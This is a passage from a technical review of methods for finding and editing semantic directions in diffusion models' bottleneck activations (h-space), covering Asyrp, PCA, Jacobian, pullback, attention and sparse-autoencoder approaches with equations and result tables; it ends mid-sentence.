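In the pictures, the smile grows steadily with the multiplier, and negative multipliers gradually move the expression the other way. This doesn't establish linear scaling, where doubling the offset would double the smile, because nobody measured the smile. Later methods rely only on the steady change. For example, *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) reuses Asyrp's small network with several output layers, one per direction, and multiplies each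 output by the desired strength.

The evidence that h-space is robust to random shifts is mixed. Kwon and colleagues tripled the length of their random shifts and still got realistic faces, with more varied changes. Haas and colleagues matched the length of their random shifts to that of directions that produced clear edits, and saw only minor changes. When they increased the length, the images degraded rapidly. Both results are consistent with h-space tolerating moderate shifts, but they differ on how large those shifts can be.

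Kwon and colleagues qualify consistency over timesteps more than any other property. Their single averaged offset sometimes altered the hair slightly, and it deviated more for edits outside the training images, such as the Pixar style. The distance between each timestep's offset and the average also grew as denoising went on. Edits such as the Pixar style continue into these later steps, which may be why one fixed offset works less well for them than for a smile.

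None of the five properties rules out side effects. An offset that made every face smile and look ten years older could have all five. By the criteria from the toy experiments, these results help show whether a direction has the same meaning everywhere, but they provide little evidence about whether it changes only one factor.

Kwon and colleagues also compared the bottleneck with other layers by training the small network on each one. Edits at the six earlier layers not adjacent to the bottleneck hardly changed the image. The two adjacent layers gave the desired edits but made the settings harder to tune, and layers closer to the output produced severe artifacts. This supports the bottleneck as the most convenient place to edit. *CASL* (2026) chooses the bottleneck on this basis, but goes further by calling its content the "most disentangled". The layer comparison only showed sample edits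 on training images and did not test whether attributes were separate.

### Do shifts to both terms cancel out?

Kwon and colleagues justify this asymmetry with Theorem 1, which states that a change $\Delta\epsilon$ to the noise prediction nearly cancels out if it enters both $P_t$ and $D_t$. Their proof depends on a small step, meaning that $\beta_t = 1-\alpha_t/\alpha_{t-1}$ is close to zero. The calculations below, which are this report's own, take $\alpha_t=0.5$ and compare the factor that multiplies $\Delta\epsilon$ in one small step with the factor in a jump across many timesteps.

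| Step | $\alpha_{t-1}$ | Factor with both terms shifted | Factor with only $P_t$ shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small step, $\beta_t=0.001$ | 0.5005 | −0.0007 | −0.71 |
| Jump | 0.55 | −0.071 | −0.74 |

For a single small step the theorem is right, since the shift almost disappears. But moving from $\alpha=0.50$ to $\alpha=0.55$ in such steps takes about 95 of them. If $\Delta\epsilon$ stays the same throughout, the 95 small factors add up to about −0.069, nearly the same as the single jump. Dividing the DDIM step by $\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}$ shows why:

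$$\frac{x_{t-1}}{\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}}=\frac{x_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}+(s_{t-1}-s_t)\,\epsilon_\theta,\qquad s_t=\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}} .$$

Over any number of steps, the differences $s_{t-1}-s_t$ add up to the final value of $s$ minus the initial one. (The small gap between −0.069 and −0.071 comes from the rescaling by $\sqrt{\alpha}$.) Using more steps therefore makes the remainder at each step smaller, but not the total. This calculation leaves out the network's response to the altered image, which could strengthen the shift or undo it.

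The experiment that Kwon and colleagues offer in support of the theorem is inconclusive. They added random noise to the noise prediction in both terms and saw no visible change in the image. If they drew that noise afresh at each step, the 95 remainders would point in different directions and mostly cancel, leaving a total about ten times the size of a single remainder instead of 95 times. But they report that an editing offset stays roughly the same across timesteps, so its remainders would accumulate.

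Haas and colleagues shifted the bottleneck in both terms. With a larger multiplier, their results came close to Asyrp's, both for directions computed from labelled examples and for those computed from a single image. These comparisons were again made by eye, but they are enough to show that shifting both terms does not erase an edit. Shifting both terms also halves the number of U-Net passes at each edited step.

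*Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models* (Jeong, Kwon and Uh, 2024) still repeats the original claim that changing h-space in both terms has a negligible effect. The earlier experiment with random noise applied its shift to the noise prediction, not to h-space.

### A simpler recipe: the mean difference

If one offset works on many faces, there may be no need to search for it with CLIP. Haas and colleagues compute it by subtraction:

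$$v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(q_i^{+}-q_i^{-}\right).$$

Here $q_i^{+}$ contains the bottleneck activations of an image with the attribute, and $q_i^{-}$ those of an image without it. To get these examples, they generated faces, scored them with a classifier trained on 40 facial attributes, and kept the highest and lowest scorers for each attribute. A separate network estimated head angle. The vector $v$ contains one set of activations per timestep. It is a direction in the strict sense because it is the same for every image it edits. They found directions for smile, age, gender, glasses and head angle, and could apply up to four edits in succession to the same face.

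Haas and colleagues do not explain why the same formula needs more than 200 examples in the starting noise but only a few at the bottleneck. The noise's high dimension may be the reason (the arithmetic is again the author's own). A starting noise consists of 196,608 independent random values and has a length of about 443. The difference between two unrelated starting noises has a length of about 627, nearly all of which has nothing to do with smiling. Averaging $n$ such differences reduces the irrelevant part to about $627/\sqrt n$, which is still 44 after 200 pairs and can hide the smile. By the bottleneck, the U-Net has already turned the noisy image into features, so the smile probably makes up a larger share of the difference between two faces, and fewer pairs are enough to reveal it.

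The choice of pairs matters as well as their number. In another experiment, Haas and colleagues used real photographs of 100 people, each with a neutral expression and several others, such as happiness and surprise. They ran DDIM backwards on the photographs, recorded the bottleneck activations, and subtracted those for the neutral expression from those for the most intense one. The resulting directions also worked on generated faces. Identity, age and gender cancel out when both sides of the subtraction show the same people. They don't cancel out this way when a classifier picks the faces, so a direction for glasses can also change age. Haas and colleagues reduce such side effects by subtracting one direction's projection onto another.

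Labelled examples remain a common way to find directions. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) describes earlier h-space methods as designed mainly to edit a given image. Its method learns a direction for an entire class from labelled examples in advance, then applies it to every new image.

### Swapping and mixing bottlenecks

Adding a small offset in h-space shows that the bottleneck activations can influence an attribute, while replacing them entirely shows how much of the image they determine. When Haas and colleagues swapped the activations recorded for two portraits, the backgrounds stayed in place, which shows that h-space does not fully describe the image. The rest depends on the starting noise and any noise added later, both of which also reach the output through the skip connections.

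Jeong and colleagues tried a similar replacement with real photographs. They converted two portraits to noise, then regenerated the first using the second's bottleneck activations. The result showed the person from the second portrait with the colours and background of the first, but it was badly distorted. Adding the second portrait's activations to the first's, instead of replacing them, caused much less distortion.

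They traced the damage to a mismatch between the bottleneck and the skip connections. Within one image, the length of the bottleneck activation vector correlates with the length of the matching skip features. The correlation is roughly 0.3 or higher, and strongest near the start of denoising. Between different images it is about zero. A transplanted bottleneck therefore arrives with the wrong length for its surroundings. Their solution is to rescale the new activations $h_t^{c}$ to the length of the original ones and then mix the two along an arc:

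$$\tilde h_t=\mathrm{Slerp}\!\left(h_t,\ \frac{\|h_t\|}{\|h_t^{c}\|}\,h_t^{c},\ \gamma\right).$$

Slerp (spherical interpolation) keeps the activations' length constant as $\gamma$ goes from 0 (all original) to 1 (all new). The next table compares slerp with plain addition and linear interpolation. FID measures how much a set of generated images differs from real ones, so lower is better. Identity similarity compares the face in the result with the face that supplied the new activations.

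| Way of combining | FID | Identity similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 49.9 | 0.358 |
| Straight-line mixing | 36.9 | 0.404 |
| Slerp | 32.1 | 0.439 |

Slerp produces better images and carries over more of the new face. Raising $\gamma$ beyond about 0.6 lowers image quality without bringing the identity closer to the new face. Jeong and colleagues normally use 0.3. They also adjust the noisy image so that the skip connections fit the new content better.

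In a test of what the bottleneck carries, 50 people judged which of the two source portraits each feature of the mixed image came from. The table gives the share who chose the portrait that supplied the bottleneck activations.

| Feature | Share |
|---|---|
| Glasses | 94% |
| Jaw line | 75% |
| Nose | 72% |
| Expression | 63% |
| Eyes | 56% |
| Make-up | 9% |
| Skin colour | 6% |
| Hair colour | 4% |

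Shapes mostly follow the bottleneck, while colours follow the rest of the network. The near-even result for eyes is hard to interpret, because at $\gamma=0.3$ much of the original bottleneck remains in the mixture. The low figures for make-up and hair colour may also be partly due to the adjustment of the noisy image, which Jeong and colleagues found helps restore those features. Still, the difference between glasses and hair colour is too large to come from chance answers. It shows that h-space does not cover every visible factor in a portrait, though it covers many that people would name first.

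Removing the skip connections does not solve this problem. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) tested this on 3D Shapes with EncDiff, a diffusion model that learns to separate factors during training. Removing the connections made the reconstructions much worse and had mixed effects on the separation of factors.

All these portrait models work without prompts. In a small trial on Stable Diffusion, Jeong and colleagues found similar but less clear effects. In *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections* (2025), Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues report that swapping Stable Diffusion's bottleneck activations changed the image almost imperceptibly, whereas swapping certain skip connections transferred the spatial layout. *ImageRAGTurbo* (2026) used spherical interpolation to blend bottleneck activations from retrieved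 pictures into another text-to-image model. This improved the match with the prompt only modestly, so the researchers then trained an adapter to do the blending.

### Offsets that change the length of the activations

The mismatch that spoils a transplant can also affect an ordinary edit. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GeoNaviDiff*, point out that adding an offset changes the length of the activation vector:

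$$\|h_t+\lambda\Delta h_t\|^2=\|h_t\|^2+2\lambda\langle h_t,\Delta h_t\rangle+\lambda^2\|\Delta h_t\|^2 .$$

Adding an offset at right angles to $h_t$ makes the middle term zero but still lengthens the vector. If the offset is half as long as $h_t$, the length grows by about 12%. The method instead rotates the activations, which keeps their length fixed, and uses a single network to predict the rotation for many attributes. The attributes come from StyleGAN, a different kind of image generator in which researchers had already found separate controls.

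Sun and colleagues also compared Asyrp with two of the small VAEs from the toy experiments, using photographs. Each cell gives FID, then OFlow, which measures how far an edit spills into other parts of the picture. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Human faces | Animal faces | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 104.8 / 0.11 | 84.5 / 0.14 | 115.5 / 0.12 |
| β-TCVAE | 96.5 / 0.12 | 72.0 / 0.13 | 92.8 / 0.13 |
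| Asyrp | 53.9 / 0.18 | 20.9 / 0.15 | 28.5 / 0.19 |
| GeoNaviDiff | 26.8 / 0.08 | 13.7 / 0.07 | 18.9 / 0.06 |

Asyrp's images are far more realistic than those of the VAEs, but its edits cause more unintended changes on all three datasets. The difference is slight for animal faces and clearer for human faces and cars. Part of this difference may come from the VAEs' blurry images, which have less detail to disturb. Sun and colleagues could not compare the methods on DCI, the score that checks whether each unit helps predict only one factor, because Asyrp has no fixed latent code to score.

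## Directions found without labels: principal components and Jacobians

Asyrp and the mean difference both start from an attribute specified in words or with labelled examples. In 2023 several groups instead looked first for changes inside the model that stand out by their size or effect, then checked what each one did to a picture.

### Principal components of the bottleneck activations

Haas and colleagues generated random portraits with their CelebA model, saved the bottleneck activations at every timestep, and ran PCA on each timestep separately. Let $H_t$ hold the activations at timestep $t$, one portrait per row, with the average subtracted. The first principal component is

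$$v_t^{(1)}=\arg\max_{\|v\|=1}\|H_t v\|^2 ,$$

the line along which the portraits differ most. The second is the best line at right angles to the first, and so on. The $j$-th editing direction then joins the $j$-th component from every timestep, with one multiplier for all of them. Joining by rank assumes that the third component at one timestep means the same as the third at the next. PCA doesn't guarantee this, because components with similar variance can swap places and the sign of each is arbitrary.

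It still worked on faces, where Haas and colleagues show components that turn the head, change the person's gender or age, or add a smile. The two strongest components produced recognisable changes, unlike the random shifts of the same length mentioned earlier.

Random directions are a weaker control than they seem, because in 32,768 dimensions a random direction typically has only about 1/181 of its length along any given axis. A random shift therefore hardly moves a portrait along the pose component. The comparison shows that a small part of h-space matters much more than the rest, but not that the principal components are the right axes within that part. A harder test would use random mixtures of the leading components, which might also give clear edits, such as turning a person's head while changing their gender.

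The components mostly made global changes and missed many local ones. The smile was the only change that Haas and colleagues saw confined to one region, and no component closed the eyes. On models of churches and bedrooms, the leading components' changes were harder to interpret. Haas and colleagues attributed the success on faces to the aligned training portraits, in which the features of every face sit in roughly the same place.

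Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) got much worse results from PCA on portraits in *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*. As a baseline for their own method, they ran PCA on the bottleneck activations of 1,000 generated images. The resulting directions mainly changed colours, and somewhat altered expression, head angle and age, but with severe distortion or entanglement. The two groups used different portrait models and samplers, and Park and colleagues may have pooled activations across timesteps, while Haas and colleagues analysed each timestep separately. Both groups' results are example pictures, so it's hard to say which difference mattered.

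### Directions that change one image most

PCA looks at how the activations vary and ignores what the U-Net does with them. Haas and colleagues' second method takes a single image and finds the small changes to its bottleneck activations that would change the noise prediction most. These come from the Jacobian, the matrix of all the rates of change, and its singular value decomposition:

$$J_t=\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta(x_t,h_t)}{\partial h_t}=U_t\Sigma_tV_t^{\top}.$$

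The columns of $V_t$ are perpendicular directions in h-space, ranked by how strongly each one affects the noise prediction. Any change in that prediction changes the estimate of the clean image by a constant multiple, so the same directions also change the estimate most. The calculation holds $x_t$ fixed, so it excludes changes through the skip connections.

For the portrait model, $J_t$ would have 196,608 rows and 32,768 columns. That is 6.4 billion numbers, or about 26 gigabytes at four bytes each, for every timestep. Power iteration finds the leading directions without storing the matrix:

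1. Start with a random unit vector $v$ in h-space.
2. Compute $u=J_tv$, the rate at which the noise prediction changes as $h_t$ moves along $v$. Automatic differentiation gives this without the full matrix.
3. Compute $J_t^{\top}u$ as the gradient of the inner product $\langle\epsilon_\theta,u\rangle$ with respect to $h_t$, treating $u$ as a constant.
4. Rescale the result to unit length and repeat from step 2.

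Each round multiplies the part of $v$ along the $i$-th singular vector by $\sigma_i^2$, the square of its singular value. If the largest singular value is twice the next, five rounds increase the first part 1,024-fold relative to the second. To find several directions at once, Haas and colleagues run a batch of vectors and make them perpendicular again after each round.

The resulting edits were much more local than those from PCA. They opened and closed the eyes or the mouth and raised the eyebrows. Haas and colleagues found each direction at one timestep but added it at all of them, because that gave the interesting effects. They also added directions found on one face to several others, with the same multiplier, and got similar changes, so a direction found on one image can work on others. The evidence is again a selection of pictures, with no count of the directions that failed to work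 on other faces.

A user who wants to edit only the mouth can multiply the noise prediction by a mask before taking the Jacobian. This ranks directions by how much they change the masked region. It doesn't penalise changes elsewhere, so a direction that changes the mouth by 3 units and the rest of the face by 10 outranks one that changes the mouth by 2 and nothing else. *Unsupervised Region-Based Image Editing of Denoising Diffusion Models* (2024) adds a step to suppress changes outside the mask. *Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis* (2024) instead splits each region's Jacobian into a part it shares with other regions and a part of its own.

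Later work took the Jacobian of the whole denoiser. LOCO Edit, introduced in *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (2024), measures how the estimated clean image responds to changes in the noisy image. This Jacobian has low rank, so a few directions account for nearly all the response. Near a given noisy image, the estimate also changes almost linearly, which allows single-step edits and, according to the paper, lets a direction found on one image work on others from the same data. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024) also found low rank at certain timesteps, and leading singular vectors that changed gender, hairstyle and colour. It interprets these vectors as a basis for a low-dimensional subspace that the model has learned. Low rank greatly narrows the search for editing directions, but infinitely many sets of axes span the same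 subspace. The singular vectors are the set ranked by strength of response, which may not be the set a person would choose.

### Measuring the noisy image through h-space

Park and colleagues edit the noisy image $x_t$ itself. The difficulty is that distances between noisy images mean little, since most of each image is noise. They therefore measure a step in the noisy image by how far it moves the bottleneck activations:

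$$\|v\|_{\text{pb}}^2=v^{\top}J_x^{\top}J_xv,\qquad J_x=\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}.$$

Park and colleagues' Jacobian, $J_x$, runs from the input to the bottleneck (h-space), whereas Haas and colleagues' runs from the bottleneck to the output. $J_x$ lets us measure the size of a change in the input by the size of the change it causes in h-space, which geometers call a pullback metric. To make $J_x$ small enough to compute, Park and colleagues summed each bottleneck channel over all its positions. The editing directions $v_i$ are the leading right singular vectors of $J_x$, and each has a counterpart $u_i=J_xv_i/\lambda_i$ in h-space, where $\lambda_i$ is the corresponding singular value.

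An edit changes $x_t$ at one timestep, and denoising then continues as usual. Edits at timestep $T$ changed coarse attributes such as hair length, and edits at $0.5T$ changed make-up, wrinkles and expression. Stronger edits take several small steps. After each step, the method recomputes the Jacobian and projects the direction onto the new leading directions, because the old direction may no longer suit the changed $x_t$. The method also rescales the contrast of the estimated clean image, because large edits otherwise came out oversaturated.

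Each of these directions is specific to one image. To find global ones, Park and colleagues compared the h-space counterparts $u_i$ across 100 samples at timestep $T$. The leading directions of different samples resembled each other far more than random directions would, so they averaged the closest matches. To edit a new image, they project the average onto that image's own leading directions and convert the result back into a change to $x_t$, so the same h-space direction produces a different change in each noisy image. The averaged directions rotated faces, changed their age and made dogs furrier. Averaging works best at early timesteps, where the response is concentrated in fewer directions. At $T$, about 25 directions accounted for half of the total response, compared with roughly 100 later on.

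Some directions were entangled. The one for long hair also turned a man into a woman, which Park and colleagues attribute to the training portraits, where few men have long hair. They found fewer directions in Stable Diffusion, and a few of these caused abrupt changes.

A later version, *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), approximates the decomposition by power iteration and transfers a chosen direction from one image to another by projection. A user who finds a direction that makes straight hair curly in one photograph can then reuse it in others.

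Two papers are relevant to whether Park and colleagues' metric is sound. *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that a metric pulled back from the finished image is useless for finding paths between images. The starting noise and the image have the same number of dimensions, so the shortest path between two noises always decodes to a straight line in pixel space, which is a cross-fade. This result doesn't apply to Park and colleagues, who measure distance in h-space. But *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) points out that a pullback metric inherits the limits of the metric it comes from. Park and colleagues' metric comes from ordinary distance between bottleneck activations. They justify this choice with Kwon and colleagues' finding that h-space is roughly linear, but the evidence for that finding is example pictures.

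### Training directions to be easy to tell apart

*Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* learns its directions by comparing pairs of images. The diffusion model generates both images from the same starting noise, but for the second it applies a random direction $k$ with random strength $s$ at the bottleneck. A second network, the reconstructor, is trained to predict $k$ and $s$ from the two images. The directions are trained jointly with it, so each one has to produce a visible change that differs from those of the others.

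A method can score well on this objective without finding meaningful directions. In an early version that only penalized pixel changes, each direction turned every digit in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, into the same meaningless pattern. The final method adds a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish shifted images from unshifted ones, and rewards shifts that it fails to detect. This kept the images realistic, and on celebrity portraits FID rose only from 15.8 to 16.7.

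Sixteen people with a background in computer vision then judged the directions. Each direction went to two of them, who saw it applied to eight examples at nine strengths. They marked it 1 if the change was smooth, consistent across all the examples and easy to interpret, and 0 otherwise.

| Dataset | Directions trained | Reconstructor accuracy | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 32 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
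| Anime faces | 128 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Celebrity portraits | 256 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Dogs | 256 | 0.87 | 0.31 |

The portraits have the highest accuracy and the lowest mark, so directions that a network can easily tell apart may still make little sense to a person. The training does not favour directions that change a single attribute. A direction that makes digits both thicker and wider is as easy to recognise as one that only makes them thicker, and the method did find such combinations. The mark is also low partly because the number of directions was deliberately set higher than the number of attributes anyone expected. An average of 0.28 over 256 directions is still equivalent to about 72 good ones. The paper gives no score for random directions to compare this with, on the grounds that they would push the images out of the model's domain.

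### Directions computed from attention weights

Anand, Vali and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Attention Decomposition for Training Free Diffusion Editing*, dispense with images altogether. They use the U-Net's self-attention layers, where the queries, keys and values all come from the image features, through the weight matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. Anand and colleagues look for the shift to the features that most changes the layer's output, and arrive at the leading eigenvectors of

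$$C=\sum_{M\in\{Q,K,V\}}W_M^{\top}W_M .$$

They add these eigenvectors to the features between timesteps $0.8T$ and $0.5T$.

The images drop out of the formula because Anand and colleagues assume that the features at these noisy timesteps are "white", meaning uncorrelated and equally variable in every direction. Learned features don't necessarily share this property with noise. If the bottleneck activations were white, PCA would have found no leading components there. The attention layer is a different part of the network, so the two results don't strictly conflict. The value term in the derivation also changes from $W_VW_V^{\top}$ to $W_V^{\top}W_V$ between the last two lines. This slip matters to anyone reproducing the derivation, because the two matrices generally have different eigenvectors.

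The test applied 15 directions to 100 portraits. SSIM measures how much of the image's structure an edit preserves, and identity similarity compares the faces before and after the edit. Higher is better for all three scores.

| Method | SSIM | Identity similarity | Directional CLIP score | Editing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asyrp | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 475 s |
| Pullback | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 80 s |
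| LOCO Edit | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 79 s |
| Self-attention weights | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 3 s |

The speed is impressive. The paper claims a 60% reduction in time, but 3 seconds instead of 79 is a 96% reduction. The quality scores are less convincing. SSIM and identity similarity are both higher when an edit changes little, and the directional CLIP score doesn't measure the size of the change, so a method that makes faint edits could lead on all three. The paper includes no human ratings and no comparison with random directions.

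### What high variance says about meaning

The model's own images vary widely along a high-variance direction, so a moderate shift along it is likely to produce activations that the rest of the network can handle. This would explain why shifts along principal components change a face without wrecking it.

It says much less about whether the direction stands for one attribute. Suppose that age and glasses each move the activations along their own direction, at right angles and with equal variance, and that the two have a correlation of 0.5 in the training portraits. PCA then returns

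$$\frac{\text{age}+\text{glasses}}{\sqrt2}\ \ (\text{variance }1.5),\qquad \frac{\text{age}-\text{glasses}}{\sqrt2}\ \ (\text{variance }0.5).$$

The first component makes people older and adds glasses, while the second makes them older and removes glasses. When age and glasses have equal variance, any positive correlation between them produces this same mixture, and with no correlation the choice of axes is arbitrary. Unequal variances reduce the mixing but don't remove it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, notes that PCA's components must be orthogonal, whereas the features that networks learn often overlap. It also reports that PCA did worse than most baselines in recent benchmarks of steering and concept detection, and that PCA generally performs worse than simple methods that use labels.

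An attribute can also be important even if it accounts for little variance. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a small network trained to output two unrelated features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. The task required both equally, but the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5%, so PCA would find the easy feature and could well miss the hard one. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that variance also depends on how common a feature is and how early the network learns it. None of these networks generated images, but the same bias could help explain why PCA on portraits found head angle and not closed eyes.

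Jacobian methods rank directions by sensitivity instead of variance, which has a similar problem. The direction with the largest singular value is the one that changes the noise prediction most, summed over pixels, so a blink may rank high in one portrait and below a shift in background colour in the next.

### Who picks and names the directions

Researchers disagree about which of these methods are unsupervised. Park and colleagues call theirs unsupervised, but Anand and colleagues' comparison lists it as requiring supervision. The search uses no labels, but someone must then look at the results, decide which are worth keeping and name them. Haas and colleagues and Park and colleagues both say that people must interpret the effects their methods find.

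Three Jacobian directions at each of 1,000 timesteps would give 3,000 candidates for a single portrait. The published figures show only a handful, so a reader can't tell whether most of the others were equally good or useless. The ratings of the shift-and-reconstruct method lack a baseline, but they are valuable because they cover every direction it trained. Small VAEs have a similar selection problem, because they also train without labels but need them for picking out a good run.

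NoiseCLR finds directions in text-to-image models by contrastive learning, which trains them to have distinct effects. *RankT2I* (2026) reports that these directions are hard to interpret because the edit depends on the strength and the timesteps chosen. A name given to a direction at one setting may therefore be wrong at another.

Other methods rely partly on a second model. *ELROND* (2026) describes work that runs PCA on CLIP embeddings of the generated images instead of on the diffusion model's activations. The components reflect differences that CLIP encodes, which are probably closer to what people notice, but they also carry over CLIP's mistakes. *SliderSpace* (2025) finds the principal directions among the images that a model produces for one prompt and trains each as a LoRA.

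Some uses of a direction don't require a name for it, such as making a batch of images more varied. *Controllable Diverse Sampling through Pullback Directions* (Dehayem Kenfouo, Zweig and colleagues, 2026) looks for the changes to a text embedding that most affect the noise prediction, and applies a different one to each image in the batch. On Stable Diffusion XL, this reduced the average similarity between images made from the same caption from 0.69 to 0.56, while the CLIP score, which measures how well images match their caption, fell slightly from 32.0 to 31.4. The gain was smaller on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where two rival methods produced more variety.

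## Sparse autoencoders: many small features instead of a few axes

PCA and the Jacobian methods return perpendicular directions, ranked by variance or effect on the image. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions, which may overlap, and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them. The method comes from work on language models, such as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben et al., 2024). Single neurons in those models often respond to several unrelated things. Image researchers adopted the method hoping that each direction would correspond to one visible property.

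### How a sparse autoencoder works

*CASL* trains an SAE on the bottleneck of a portrait model. It treats each of the 64 positions in the 8×8 grid as a separate vector $h$ of 512 numbers. The encoder and decoder are

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h+e(t)-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}} .$$

Here $e(t)$ is a learned vector for the timestep, the two $b$ terms are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The code $z$ has 65,536 units, 128 for every channel. Each unit has its own column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is a direction in h-space, and $\hat h$ is the sum of these columns weighted by $z$. Training minimises

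$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1 ,$$

where $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the units' activations. Without this second term, the SAE could copy its input and learn nothing, because it has far more units than it needs. The penalty makes every active unit cost something, so the SAE has to describe each activation with few of them.

A small VAE, by contrast, has only a handful of units, and each informative unit takes some value for every image. An SAE is built on the assumption that images can have many possible properties, but that any one image shows only a few. For example, a portrait model has to handle hats, beards and earrings, though most faces have none of them. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. Their small overlaps cause little interference if few units are active at once.

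The sparsity penalty also favors particular axes, which the VAE's normal distribution doesn't. Suppose one feature is present at strength 1 and another is absent. The code is (1, 0), which has a penalty of 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the code to (0.71, 0.71) and raises the penalty to 1.41.

But the code with the lowest sparsity penalty isn't always the one a person would choose. The post *sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption* shows analytically that a sparsity penalty leads to "absorption" when one feature implies another, as "Samoyed" implies "dog". On a picture of a Samoyed, separate, perpendicular units for "dog" and "Samoyed" incur a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while one unit pointing along the diagonal between them incurs 1.41. The "dog" unit then doesn't activate on Samoyeds, so its label is wrong for them.

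Dictionary size can also be misleading. In CASL's SAE, only 1.08% of the 65,536 units, or about 700, had an average activation above the chosen threshold. The others may represent rare features or nothing at all, since either would produce a low average.

### From one unit in h-space to a survey of layers

The workshop paper *H-Space Sparse Autoencoders* (Ijishakin et al., 2024) applied SAEs to h-space and found that changing a single unit at a single timestep produced meaningful changes in the image. Asyrp's smile edit, by comparison, acts over about half of the timesteps. The SAE result shows that one unit can influence an image, but that unit may still change several attributes at once.

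Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Revelio*, studied what the units respond to and did not use them to edit images. They passed photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt and averaged each layer's activations over all positions. They then trained a k-sparse autoencoder for each layer and timestep. This variant needs no sparsity penalty, because it keeps the $k$ largest units and sets the rest to zero:

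$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad k=32 .$$

Specificity was measured for the 1,000 most strongly activated units. Each unit's score is the standard deviation of the class labels of the ten images that activated it most. A lower score means that the unit responds to fewer classes.

| Layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Pet breeds | Caltech-101 objects | ImageNet |
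|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 9.48 | 9.35 | 25.35 |
| First expanding block | 9.90 | 15.65 | 29.10 |
| Second expanding block | 8.59 | 21.33 | 34.3 |
| Third expanding block | 9.67 | 25.61 | 36.38 |

The bottleneck separates broad classes such as ships and elephants best, while the second expanding block separates pet breeds best. In Kim and colleagues' examples, bottleneck units respond to side views of dogs or animals on a blanket, while units in the second expanding block respond to breeds such as Persian cats or Newfoundlands. This agrees with the finding from portraits that the bottleneck carries shape better than surface detail.

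The measure is flawed because class labels have no natural order. If the 37 breeds are numbered from 1 to 37, a unit that responds to breeds 1 and 2 looks much purer than one that responds to breeds 1 and 37. Ten random images would score about 10, so even the best layer's 8.59 is not far from chance. The result for breeds is more convincing because Kim and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier on the same layers. It identified 70.0% of pets correctly from the bottleneck and 88.6% from the second expanding block.

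Purity also varied with the timestep: on Caltech-101, the bottleneck units scored 8.17 at timestep 200, where they were purest, and 16.65 at timestep 500 (lower is purer). Asyrp's smile edit acts even earlier in denoising, on noisier images. The units are therefore easiest to name at different timesteps from those where h-space edits have worked best.

Kim and colleagues also compared architectures. Units in Stable Diffusion 2.1 were less breed-specific than those in version 1.5 (9.67 against 8.59, where lower means more specific). In a diffusion transformer, the middle block had the most breed-specific units, at 9.05, and a classifier trained on it was as accurate as one trained on the best U-Net layer. But the transformer had no units for pose or composition like those in the U-Net's bottleneck.

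### How CASL ties a concept to a few units

Researchers usually name an SAE unit by looking at the images that activate it most. *CASL* argues that this works poorly for images because a smile also changes the cheeks, eyes and face shape. It therefore starts with a concept and looks for the corresponding units. For supervision, it uses pairs of texts such as "face" and "smiling face", with 1,000 photographs for each concept, without image labels.

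With the SAE frozen, the method trains a linear map from the code to a shift in the bottleneck activations:

$$\Delta h=W_\Delta z+b_\Delta .$$

Training uses essentially the same CLIP-based loss as Asyrp. The method then ranks the units by the size of their weights in $W_\Delta$ and keeps the top $k$. To test them, it adds

$$\Delta h_c=W_\Delta(\alpha\odot z),$$

where $\alpha$ is the editing strength for the chosen units and zero for all others, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

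If only unit $i$ is chosen, the shift is $\alpha z_i w_i$, where $w_i$ is the unit's column in $W_\Delta$. This column comes from training with CLIP and is not the unit's direction in the SAE's decoder. The unit's activation determines only where and how strongly the shift applies. A unit that has zero activation on unsmiling faces could not add a smile to them, so the unit CASL uses for smiling cannot be a simple smile detector.

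In a second test that supports this reading, a linear classifier learns to recognise each attribute from the chosen units alone. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Attribute | 1 unit | 4 units | 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 67.1% | 85.1% | 99.3% |
| Big nose | 67.5% | 73.6% | 81.8% |
| Young | 65.5% | 75.7% | 85.5% |
| No beard | 75.7% | 85.1% | 92.9% |
| Blond hair | 67.7% | 84.3% | 93.8% |

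One unit carries some information about each attribute, but not enough to recognise it reliably. The information about a smile, for example, is spread over many units. Edits, however, are most precise when they use a single unit's column, and they become less precise as more units are added.

### CASL's editing scores and its comparison with Concept Sliders

*CASL* measures precision with the Editing Precision Ratio (EPR):

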